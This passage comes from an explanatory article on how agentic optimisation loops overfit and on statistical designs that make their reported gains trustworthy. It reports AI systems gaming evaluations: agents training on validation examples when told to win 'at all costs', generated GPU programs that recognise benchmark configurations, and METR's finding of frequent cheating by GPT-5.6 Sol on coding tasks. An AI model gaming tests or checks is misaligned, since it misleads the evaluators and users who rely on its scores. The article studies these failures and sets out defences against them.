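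When the searches were repeated with one-bit feedback (improved or not), their holdout results were as good as those of the full-score searches, or slightly better, on all eight datasets. This suggests that the exact size of each improvement was of little use to the explorer.

However, besides the one bit of feedback, the agent still had all the training data, on which it could measure whatever it liked. When *TrajEvo* removed the counts of which guesses came closest, its programs became less accurate on held-out data. But those counts came from the only scenes on which the search scored its programs. Richer feedback may matter more when the agent has no other data to learn from.

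### When the agent can open the validation data

If the compressibility explanation is right, gains from exploiting particular validation examples should disappear when a fresh agent works from a summary. To check this, Bertran and colleagues tried to make the explorer overfit by giving it the validation examples themselves and telling it to maximise the score "at all costs". For several tasks, they also used smaller validation sets or added wrong labels, which rewards memorising.

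At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the result on the validation data was more than 10% better, in relative terms, than on the holdout data. For example, an accuracy of 90% on validation and 80% on holdout would count. The agents often produced this gap by training the model directly on validation examples. As they did, the validation score kept improving while the holdout score levelled off or got worse.

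As predicted, fresh agents given summaries of up to 128 tokens could not reproduce these gains. Failure to reproduce a result identified all 38 overfitted checkpoints, but it also wrongly flagged 6 of the 64 that were not overfitted.

The change in behaviour has several possible causes, as in the Quran experiment. The agents had new instructions, access to the examples and, in some tasks, data that rewarded memorising. Access was probably essential, since an agent can't train on examples it can't open. But it is unclear how often the agents would have trained on the examples under neutral instructions.

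### A tuned agent on unfamiliar tasks

The held-out cases in these experiments were of the same kind as the others. In *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?*, Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi (2026) instead tuned an agent on 12 hard tasks and then tested it on 10 new ones that had little in common with the first 12. The tasks came from Terminal-Bench 2.0, a collection of jobs that an agent does through a computer's command line, such as recovering a password or configuring a web server.

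The researchers compared three ways of tuning the agent. GEPA has an LLM read records of the agent's attempts and rewrite the agent's prompt. Meta Harness edits the code around the model. RELAI-VCL can change both the prompt and the code, and rejects any change that breaks a task the agent could already do. The researchers work for the company that makes RELAI-VCL.

GEPA raised the success rate on the 12 tuning tasks from 62.5% to 70.8%. On all 22 tasks together, it scored 54.5%, less than the untuned agent's 56.8%. Since the 22 tasks include the 12 used for tuning, this understates the loss on the new ones. The agent tried each task twice, so the percentages convert into successful attempts, and subtraction gives the results for the new tasks:

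| Agent | 12 tuning tasks (24 attempts) | 10 new tasks (20 attempts) |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 15 | 10 |
| Tuned with GEPA | 17 | 7 |
| Tuned with Meta Harness | 16 | 14 |
| Tuned with RELAI-VCL | 19 | 13 |

GEPA's success rate on the new tasks was 35%, compared with 50% for the untuned agent. Wang and colleagues say that RELAI-VCL transferred best. It did best across all 22 tasks, but Meta Harness did slightly better on the 10 new ones. These differences amount to a few attempts and could easily be due to chance.

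The prompt itself is better evidence that GEPA overfitted. It grew from 5 lines to 103, and the additions were lessons named after individual tasks. Meta Harness made more general changes, such as detecting more reliably when a command has finished.

GEPA doesn't always overfit like this. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) tested it on 600 held-out examples of the same kind as those used for tuning. Accuracy rose by about 19 percentage points on TREC, which involves sorting questions by type, and by 1 to 2 points on Banking77, which involves sorting messages from bank customers. It didn't rise on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, because the model already solved 95% of them. The scores GEPA used to choose its prompts overstated its held-out accuracy, but the improvement on TREC still carried over to new examples. Lessons are more likely to carry over between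 questions of the same type than between tasks as different as recovering a password and assembling DNA.

### Programs that recognise the benchmark

A program can also check whether it is running under test conditions, which Gallego (2026) calls benchmark fingerprinting in *Gaming Without an Attacker*. In that study, three LLMs wrote programs for a graphics processor, and a search loop kept a new version only if it ran faster in a few measured configurations, such as particular problem sizes. After 10 to 15 rounds, Gallego ran the final program once in a configuration that the search had not used.

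Of 53 programs that were at least 5% faster than the original in the measured configurations, 37 were also faster in the new configuration. Most of the other 16 had a highly tuned part for the measured conditions and a slow or incorrect part for everything else. One was eight times as fast as the original in the measured configurations but 10% slower in the new one. These programs resemble the invented tracking program that recognised each recording.

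The task descriptions asked for programs that work in any configuration, and no one told the models to exploit the benchmark. But the loop rewarded only speed in the configurations it measured, so a version could score highest even if it performed poorly in others.

The failure rate of 30% depends on what counts as a failure. In two of the 16 failures, the program had a genuine improvement, but the new configuration was already running at the limit of the hardware. Four other programs passed only because they contained code specific to the new configuration, which the task description had disclosed in most cases. Removing the two from the failures and adding the four gives 18 of 53, or 34%. Gallego used one type of chip and ran each combination of task and model only once, so the true rate could be quite different.

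### A search whose held-out scores kept rising

In *Competing at Every Price Point with Agentic Evolution*, Borthwick (2026) had agents write other agents and found no such decline. One task was to solve data-science programming problems, with 100 examples for tuning and 900 held out. The other was to find scientific papers that match a request, with 66 examples for tuning and 267 held out.

His system, RoboPhD, draws a new random batch of 14 or 20 tuning examples each round. Three agents compete on the batch, and the system updates a ranking like the one used for chess players. An LLM then studies the agents' code and mistakes, with access to the correct answers, and writes the next agent. Its instructions include three reminders that the goal is to do well on unseen problems and that the batch is only a means to that end.

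Borthwick tested four runs at five points each, from the starting program to the final winner. The held-out score rose at every step in all four. An agent is less likely to stay on top by luck when the batch keeps changing, and the LLM's notes show that it sometimes rejected a special case because the case would not generalise. But each run used every example about three to five times, so changing the batch could not have prevented memorising on its own.

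Rising scores do not rule out overfitting, though. The agents spent more money on each question as the search went on, because they called more models or stronger ones. That extra spending can raise the held-out score even if some of the new code is overfitted. Overfitting could also appear as a transfer gap that widens while both scores improve. A comparison at equal cost per question would show more clearly what the later rounds contributed.

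These results also complicate the argument from short descriptions. The starting programs had 46 to 121 lines, while the winners that Borthwick submitted to public leaderboards had 302 to 2,781. A long program can still follow a short plan, such as querying three models and calling a stronger one if they disagree, so length alone is a poor indicator of overfitting. Giving a fresh agent a 32-token summary of the winner would be a more direct test.

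In *Agentic Data Engineering for LLMs* (2026), agents developed strategies for training language models, using a score on problems from the 2024 edition of AIME, a mathematics contest with 30 problems a year. Late in one search, that score rose from 47.8% to 54.4%, a gain of about two problems, but scores on held-out benchmarks stopped tracking it. The paper calls this consistent with overfitting.

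### Why the results differ

The number of rounds does not explain which gains carried over. Some of the GPU programs failed after 10 to 15 rounds, while the searches with hidden validation data continued for up to several hundred without overfitting. The studies also differ in how many cases the agent tuned on, what it could see, and how similar the new cases were:

| Study | Cases for tuning | What the agent saw | Amount of search | New cases | Result on new cases |
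|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Askarbekuly and colleagues, second experiment | 151 recordings | Scores and failures, without printed answers | 7–22 rounds | Same kind | Codex's later rounds added little |
| Bertran and colleagues, data hidden | 5,000 or more examples | A score or one bit | Up to several hundred rounds | Same kind | Gains carried over |
| Bertran and colleagues, data open | Fewer in some tasks | All validation examples | 102 checkpoints | Same kind | Large gap at 38 checkpoints |
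| Wang and colleagues, GEPA | 12 tasks | Records of attempts | 200 attempts | Different tasks | Below the untuned agent |
| Gallego | A few configurations | Speed in each one | 10–15 rounds | Different configurations | 16 of 53 gains lost |
| Borthwick | 66 or 100 examples | Answers for a new batch each round | 14–23 rounds | Same kind | Rose at every checkpoint |

The explanation that best fits the results is how similar the new cases were to the tuning cases. When both came from the same source, the gains mostly held up, unless the agent could train on the validation data. When the new cases were deliberately different, some results fell below the starting point. The two studies that used different kinds of cases also had the fewest tuning cases, so either factor could be responsible.

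Seeing the answers seems risky but not always harmful. Codex stored answers when its reports contained them. RoboPhD's LLM also saw the answers, but its agents still improved on new problems. RoboPhD changed the batch every round and stressed the real goal, but no one has tested whether either precaution mattered.

A loop that tunes a tracking program on 14 flights is closer to the GPU experiment than to the searches with thousands of validation examples. It uses few scenes, the program can tell them apart, and the engineer often wants to fly somewhere new. Tuning a few simulator parameters carries less of this risk, because they cannot store a separate answer for each scene.

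### One model, three time horizons

If an agent cheats on some tasks, its overall result depends on how the evaluator counts those tasks. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had this problem in June 2026 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR measures a model's 50% time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time. Length here means the time a person would need for the task. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out that the time horizon is not how long the model can keep running.

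According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test consists of more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a whole day. METR (2026) detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. R&D World reports three estimates of the time horizon:

| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated 50% time horizon |
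|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours (interval from 13 to 11,400 hours) |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours |

The rule for counting cheating can have a large effect on the estimated time horizon. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks that would each take a person 16 hours. It solves three honestly, fails three honestly and cheats on four. If cheating counts as failure, its success rate is 30% and its estimated time horizon would be below 16 hours. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 70% and the estimate would be above 16 hours. If the evaluator leaves those attempts out, the rate is 50% and the estimate would be about 16 hours. When cheating is common on the longest tasks, counting it as success can push the estimate well beyond the length of any task in the test.

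Leaving out the attempts in which METR detected cheating removes much of the evidence about long tasks, which is why the interval is so wide. Counting them as failures measures how often the model delivers a legitimate solution. This can underestimate the model's ability, because the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly if cheating had been impossible. It can also overestimate how often the solutions are legitimate, because any cheating that METR did not detect still counts as success. METR does not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement.

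## How can a loop be run so that its gains can be trusted?

Most decisions that make a gain believable are made before the agent starts: which scenes it will see, which stay hidden, and what result would count as success. Statistical methods published since 2015 let an engineer reuse hidden data to some extent, but their guarantees require far more scenes than most trajectory tasks have.

### Thirty scenes in three groups

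Suppose a company has recordings of a delivery robot from 30 buildings, one from each, and wants an agent to improve the program that tracks the robot's position. The engineer could proceed as follows:

1. Divide the buildings at random into 15 tuning scenes, 5 selection scenes and 10 held-out scenes. Write down the error measure, the maximum number of rounds and the test that will decide whether the program improved.
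2. Let the agent work on the 15 tuning scenes.
3. After every ten rounds, have a separate script score the best candidate so far on the 5 selection scenes, without showing the agent the result. Stop when this error has not fallen for two checks in a row, and keep the candidate with the lowest selection error.
4. Freeze that candidate. Run it and the original program once on the 10 held-out scenes, and report the result whatever it is.

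The scenes used for selection must be kept separate because choosing among saved versions is itself a search. In the earlier tracking example, luck shifted a program's error in a single scene by about 3.7 cm, so its average over five scenes would vary by about 1.7 cm. If the script checks six equally good versions with a true error of 10 cm, and luck affects each independently, the best will appear to have an error of about 7.9 cm. The five scenes can help decide when to stop, but the final program's score on them is not a reliable estimate of its true error.

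All of the company's recordings from one building belong in the same group. Splitting by frame would be much worse, because each group would contain near-copies of frames in the others.

The right unit for splitting data into tuning and test sets depends on the claim. Askarbekuly and colleagues split their Quran recitations by recording, but the 151 tuning recordings came from only nine people. Some of those people may also appear in the held-out recordings, so the results are better evidence of performance on new recordings than of performance with new users.

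Testing a claim about a different kind of scene requires scenes of that kind. If the company also wants to use the robot outdoors, the engineer should add outdoor recordings to the test and report the results on them separately, since an average over both kinds could hide a failure outdoors.

When cases are easy to obtain, the held-out group can be much larger. *HarnessCompass* (2026) describes a method for improving an agent's harness (the prompts, tools and code around the model). It tunes on 50 programming tasks, tests on 450 others, and reports both scores. With only a dozen scenes, the engineer can instead run the whole loop several times and withhold a different group each time, as *TrajEvo* does with its five datasets. This tests the tuning procedure rather than one finished program, but it multiplies the computation needed.

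### Nine wins in ten

Suppose the final test gives these errors in centimetres:

| Held-out building | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original program | 12 | 8 | 15 | 9 | 11 | 7 | 14 | 10 | 13 | 11 | 11.0 |
| Tuned program | 9 | 7 | 11 | 7 | 8 | 6 | 10 | 8 | 10 | 18 | 9.4 |

The tuned program wins in nine buildings and loses in one. If the two programs were equally likely to win in any building, each of the $2^{10}=1{,}024$ patterns of wins and losses would be equally likely. One pattern has ten wins and ten patterns have nine, and the same number favour the original program. The two-sided sign test therefore gives

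$$p=\frac{2\,(1+10)}{1{,}024}\approx 0.02.$$

In a two-sided sign test, winning on eight of ten scenes would give the tuned program a p-value of 0.11, which misses the usual 0.05 threshold. With six scenes, it has to win on all of them to pass, which gives 2/64, or 0.03. With five, winning on all of them gives only 2/32, or 0.06, so the test needs at least six scenes. The same minimum applies to the outdoor recordings. Running each program 20 times in every building makes the error estimates more precise but doesn't add scenes.

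The sign test ignores the size of the changes. If the tuned program's error in building 10 had been 40 cm, its mean error would have been 11.6 cm, worse than the original program's, but the p-value would still be 0.02. The engineer should therefore report the size of the changes. The mean error fell by 1.6 cm, and the median change was a fall of 2.5 cm. A 98% interval for the median change across all such buildings runs from the second-smallest to the second-largest of the ten changes, here from a fall of 4 cm to a fall of 1 cm.

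Failing the test would be weak evidence that the program had not improved. A program that wins in 80% of buildings has only a 38% chance of winning in at least nine out of ten. A second test after more tuning needs new buildings, because reusing the same ten would make them selection scenes. An engineer who tests 20 useless versions on the same ten buildings has about a 19% chance that at least one wins nine or more times, if the results are independent.

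### What the agent can see

The ten held-out scenes remain a fair test however much the agent learns about the 15 tuning scenes. Limiting what it sees of the tuning scenes is meant to make overfitting harder. Access to the other 15 scenes is more serious because it can invalidate the test.

After their experience with the Quran task, Askarbekuly and colleagues recommend that reports of failures show the input and the agent's output but never the correct answer. For a tracking program, the script could return the average error for each recording and a note that the error grows mostly in sharp turns. It should not return the difference from the true position at every time step, because those differences would reveal the recorded path.

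They also recommend isolating each run "by construction, not instruction". They had to discard one Claude Code run because they had started it in a folder that contained the test file. They give each run a fresh copy of the project without the test data. They never reuse a folder's name, because an agent's long-term memory may be tied to it, and they check that memory after every run. Before the agents started, they recorded a digital fingerprint of the data and the scoring script so that they could detect any later change.

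Bertran and colleagues enforced the same separation by having a program outside the agent's workspace score each model and return only the permitted feedback. An LLM may still have seen a public benchmark during its training, so the researchers suggest testing on data collected after that training ended. A robotics company can do this fairly easily by making new recordings and keeping them private.

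Restricting feedback has a cost, because an agent that sees only a score has to guess what went wrong. Lee, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Harness*, measured this with an agent that improved the harness of a text classifier. They varied what the agent could read about earlier candidates:

| Feedback besides the code | Median accuracy of candidates (%) | Best accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Scores only | 34.6 | 41.3 |
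| Scores and summaries written by an LLM | 34.9 | 38.7 |
| Scores and full records of each run | 50.0 | 56.7 |

The summaries hardly helped, perhaps because they left out the details needed to trace a failure to a line of code. The best accuracy in the table probably overstates performance on new data, since the method averaged 48.6% on separate test sets. That average was still 7.7 points above the best existing harness in the comparison, and the agent had never seen the test results.

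A sensible compromise for the robot is to give the agent detailed records from the tuning scenes, such as camera images, the number of tracked points and the time of each failure, but not the true path. The agent gets nothing from the held-out scenes, so testing on them will show whether it has still overfit the tuning scenes.

### Releasing a score only when it improves

The design above uses each held-out scene once. An engineer who wants to consult the same validation data throughout a search can limit what each answer reveals. The Ladder of Blum and Hardt does this with a fixed step size, which in this example is 1 cm:

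1. Score the new candidate privately on the validation data.
2. Compare its error with the last released score.
3. If the error is lower by more than 1 cm, round it to the nearest centimetre and release it as the new best score.
4. Otherwise, release the old best score again.

Suppose the best score so far is 10 cm. A candidate with an error of 9.4 cm still gets a score of 10 cm because the improvement is too small. A candidate with an error of 8.7 cm gets 9 cm. The next, at 8.4 cm, also gets 9 cm, so the agent can't tell whether it was slightly better or much worse. If errors lie between 0 and 1 m and each drop in the released score is at least 1 cm, the score can drop at most about 100 times, which limits the number of possible score histories however many candidates the agent submits.

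The guarantee covers only the best score so far, not the score of every candidate. Blum and Hardt prove that with $n$ independent validation cases and $k$ submissions, a suitable step size keeps the error in this best score to the order of $(\log(kn)/n)^{1/3}$. Because $k$ appears only inside the logarithm, this bound grows slowly as more candidates are tested on the same cases.

Choosing the step size in advance is difficult, so they also give a version that sets it from the data. It compares the two candidates case by case and releases a new score only if the average improvement exceeds one standard error. The required improvement would be about 1 cm with 15 scenes and differences that have a standard deviation of 3.9 cm. This version withstood their voting attack, apart from the small bias that comes from picking the luckiest entry. It also barely changed the ranking of 1,785 real entries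 from a photo-rating competition, so honest competitors would have lost little. But the proven guarantee does not cover this version, and they call its significance test "primarily heuristic".

Bertran and colleagues reduce the answer to one bit:

1. Before the search, fix the maximum number of queries and of improvements, for example 50 and 7.
2. Score each candidate privately.
3. If it beats the best so far by any amount, make it the new best and answer "improved". Otherwise answer "not improved".
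4. Stop when either limit is reached.

The first candidate always counts as an improvement because there is nothing to beat. By the $j$-th improvement, the other $j-1$ could have occurred at any of the remaining 49 queries, which gives $N_j=\binom{49}{j-1}$ histories. The researchers divide the permitted 5% error probability equally among the seven improvements. The union bound then gives a half-width of

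$$\varepsilon_j=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2N_j\cdot 7/0.05)}{2n}}.$$

The published example has 5,000 validation cases. The last column applies the same formula to 12 scenes:

| Improvement | Possible histories | Half-width, 5,000 cases (percentage points) | Half-width, 12 scenes (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | 2.4 | 48 |
| 4th | 18,424 | 3.9 | 80 |
| 7th | 13,983,816 | 4.7 | 96 |

With 5,000 cases, the interval remains useful through all seven improvements. Bertran and colleagues applied the method to five classification tasks, and validation and held-out accuracy differed by at most 1.9 points, well inside the intervals. For errors between 0 and 1 m, one percentage point corresponds to 1 cm, so 12 scenes would give an interval of ±48 cm even for the first candidate. Narrowing the interval to ±5 cm for the seventh improvement would take about 4,400 independent scenes.

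One-bit feedback may still be worthwhile with a dozen scenes because it gives the agent less to fit. It did not reduce performance in the long searches described earlier, but it cannot replace the final test on new scenes.

### An error budget for every possible history

An engineer often only needs to decide whether to replace the current program with a new one, which doesn't require an interval around each score. REUSE, which Sun and colleagues published in September 2026, tries to ensure that every replacement, or promotion, is a real improvement. With probability at least 95%, it makes no false promotion in the entire search.

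In each round, the agent uses its own development data to prepare up to $K$ candidates. A separate program compares each candidate with the current system on a fixed evaluation set. For pass/fail tasks, it counts the cases that only the candidate passes and those that only the current system passes, and applies a one-sided sign test. If at least one candidate gets a small enough p-value, the program promotes the one with the largest average gain. The agent learns which candidate won, if any, but not the scores.

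The required p-value gets smaller as the search continues. If $p$ promotions have occurred before round $t$, each comparison gets an error budget of

$$\delta_{t,p}=\frac{0.05}{t(t+1)\,(p+1)(p+2)\,\binom{t-1}{p}K^{p+1}}.$$

The factors $t(t+1)$ and $(p+1)(p+2)$ spread the 5% over an unlimited number of rounds and promotions. The binomial coefficient counts the rounds in which the earlier promotions could have occurred. The power of $K$ accounts for which candidate won each earlier promotion and which is chosen in the current round. With one candidate per round, the budget is 0.0125 in round 1 but only about 0.00000006 in round 20 after two promotions. Part of each budget is used for a lower bound on the size of the gain, and the sum of these bounds is a certified minimum for the total improvement.

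The guarantee depends on two assumptions. First, the evaluation cases must be an independent sample that was not used to prepare the agent, the development data or the starting system. An LLM that trained on the benchmark violates this assumption. Second, the evaluation cases may influence the search only through the promotion decisions, which is no longer true if the agent opens the evaluation file.

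Sun and colleagues tested REUSE in the 200-round search mentioned earlier, in which an LLM tuned a program that predicts the type of forest from data about the land. They measured the true gain on 50,000 other examples. These are the results of 30 runs with an evaluation set of 2,000 examples:

| Rule for promotion | True gain (percentage points) | Promotions per run | False promotions in all 30 runs |
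|---|---|---|---|
| Best score wins | 7.04 | 13.0 | 75 |
| Separate test at 0.05 for each candidate | 6.45 | 6.4 | 4 |
| Error budget divided equally | 2.35 | 1.3 | 0 |
| REUSE | 7.02 | 3.2 | 0 |

Picking the best score led to almost the same final gain as REUSE, so the false promotions did little harm to the finished system. REUSE's advantage here is a record in which every accepted change is an improvement. That matters when an engineer wants to know which changes worked, or when each change has its own drawbacks.

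REUSE's large lead over the equally divided budget is harder to explain. With eight candidates per round, an equal division gives each comparison a budget of about 0.00003, and REUSE would always be stricter than that after its first promotion. One possible reason is that REUSE can use development data to narrow each round to a single candidate before the test, which raises the budget. With 10,000 evaluation examples, the lead was smaller, at 7.19 points against 6.90.

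For a dozen scenes, REUSE is too strict to be of much use. Suppose a tracking program passes a scene if its error is below 10 cm, the agent submits one candidate per round, and half of each budget goes to the sign test. To be promoted in the first round, a candidate would have to turn at least eight of the 12 scenes from fail to pass, even if none went from pass to fail. At most four scenes would then still fail, too few to justify another promotion.

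### Correcting the report after the search

SIREN, which Zhang and colleagues proposed in May 2026 in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, begins when the search is over. It places no limits on what the agent saw during tuning, but it needs a separate set of evaluation cases. The engineer freezes a shortlist of candidates, and the procedure then runs as follows:

1. Divide the evaluation cases at random into two halves.
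2. Score every candidate on one half and turn the scores into weights, with higher weights for better candidates.
3. Score the candidates on the other half and calculate the weighted average.
4. Repeat this with ten different splits and average the results.

To calculate a confidence interval, SIREN estimates how much each evaluation case affected the final number through both the weights and the scores. It then gives the cases random weights 2,000 times and measures how much the result varies. This is a form of the bootstrap that does not require running the search again. Its theory assumes a fixed shortlist and many independent cases.

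The weights determine what the result means. In the main experiments, a candidate with accuracy $s$ gets a weight proportional to $e^{s}$. Suppose five candidates have accuracies of 80%, 70%, 60%, 50% and 40%. Their weights are 24%, 22%, 20%, 18% and 16%, so SIREN would report about 62%, although an engineer would almost certainly deploy the candidate with 80%. The 62% correctly measures how well a user would do on average by picking a candidate at random with those weights. Dividing the accuracies by 0.05 before taking the exponential would give the best candidate a weight of 86%.

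Zhang and colleagues tuned prompts for eleven models on mathematics and law questions. Reporting the best score on the evaluation data overstated the reference value by 1.0 to 3.1 percentage points on average, while SIREN was within 0.2 points. But the reference value uses SIREN's own weighting rule. When the researchers compared each method with the quantity it was meant to estimate, the average absolute errors were 0.22 points for the best score and 0.24 for SIREN. Both methods also correctly identified whether tuning had helped in 165 of 176 cases. Selection bias on the evaluation data was evidently small in these experiments.

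Softer weights have an advantage when candidates are nearly tied. In a simulation, 95% intervals contained the true value only 89.8% of the time when the method always picked the top scorer, compared with 93.7% to 96.0% with SIREN's weights. But an engineer with ten held-out scenes would have only five in each half, so freezing one candidate and testing it once is simpler and easier to interpret.

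### Testing the purpose as well as the error

All of these methods protect against lucky results, but none can detect that a score measures the wrong thing. If late timestamps distort the error on every flight, REUSE will correctly show that changing the timestamps lowers the error, even if the system works no better. The engineer needs at least one measure of how well the system serves its purpose that the agent neither sees nor optimises.

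For the delivery robot, this could be whether it stops close enough to its charging dock. A recording can't show this, because the tuned program would have steered the robot differently. Someone has to take the robot back to some of the held-out buildings and try both programs. If the robot docks in 31 of 50 attempts with the original program and 32 of 50 with the tuned one, the lower trajectory error has not visibly improved docking. Once the docking results go into the agent's prompt, they become another score the agent can tune to, and the engineer needs a different check.

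The report should also show each part of any combined score and the results for the worst scenes. In the ten buildings above, the mean error fell from 11.0 to 9.4 cm, but the largest error rose from 15 to 18 cm. Building 10 deserves a closer look before the company installs the new program. The averages in *Meta-Harness* also combine uneven results. Its classifier gained 16 points over the best existing harness on criminal charges and 9 points on diseases, but lost 2 points on chemical reactions.

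Askarbekuly and colleagues also recommend writing down predictions before the experiment, as they did for the Quran task, because a surprising result is easier to take seriously when the prediction is on record.

### The same budget without the agent

A real gain on held-out scenes doesn't show that the agent's reasoning produced it, since keeping the best of many random settings can also lower the error. A fair control draws random settings from the same ranges as the agent, uses the same number of simulator runs, and goes through the same selection and final test. Swim2Real used random directions as this control. When the candidates are programs, the control can be programs that an LLM writes independently, without seeing any scores. *Meta-Harness* includes such a control with the same number of evaluations. The engineer should also count the cost of the LLM, which may exceed that of a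 fast simulator.

This comparison can change the conclusion considerably. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, compared an evolving harness with repeated attempts on the 89 command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1. Each method had a budget of five attempts per task. These are the average success rates for three models:

| Method | Without test results (%) | With test results (%) |
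|---|---|---|
| Original harness, one attempt | 68.2 | 67.6 |
| Original harness, best of five attempts | 72.3 | 82.0 |
| Evolved harness | 67.4 | 69.7 |

When the model chose the best of its five attempts without test results, it beat the evolved harness by almost 5 points. The right-hand column is less fair to the harness because the tests identified a successful attempt for each task. That is impossible on a new task without tests, whereas a better harness could be reused. But even when a task counted as solved if any attempt during the evolution succeeded, the rate was 79.0%, still below 82.0%. Most of the apparent benefit of evolving the harness therefore came from making several attempts.

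The result was different for long games with unfamiliar rules and detailed feedback. At equal cost, adapting the harness to each game improved the score by 80% over repeated refinement with a fixed harness on ARC-AGI-3, and by 11% on another set of games. These gains were measured on the same games the harness was adapted to, so they show that feedback can help more than extra attempts, but not that the adapted harness would help in a new game.
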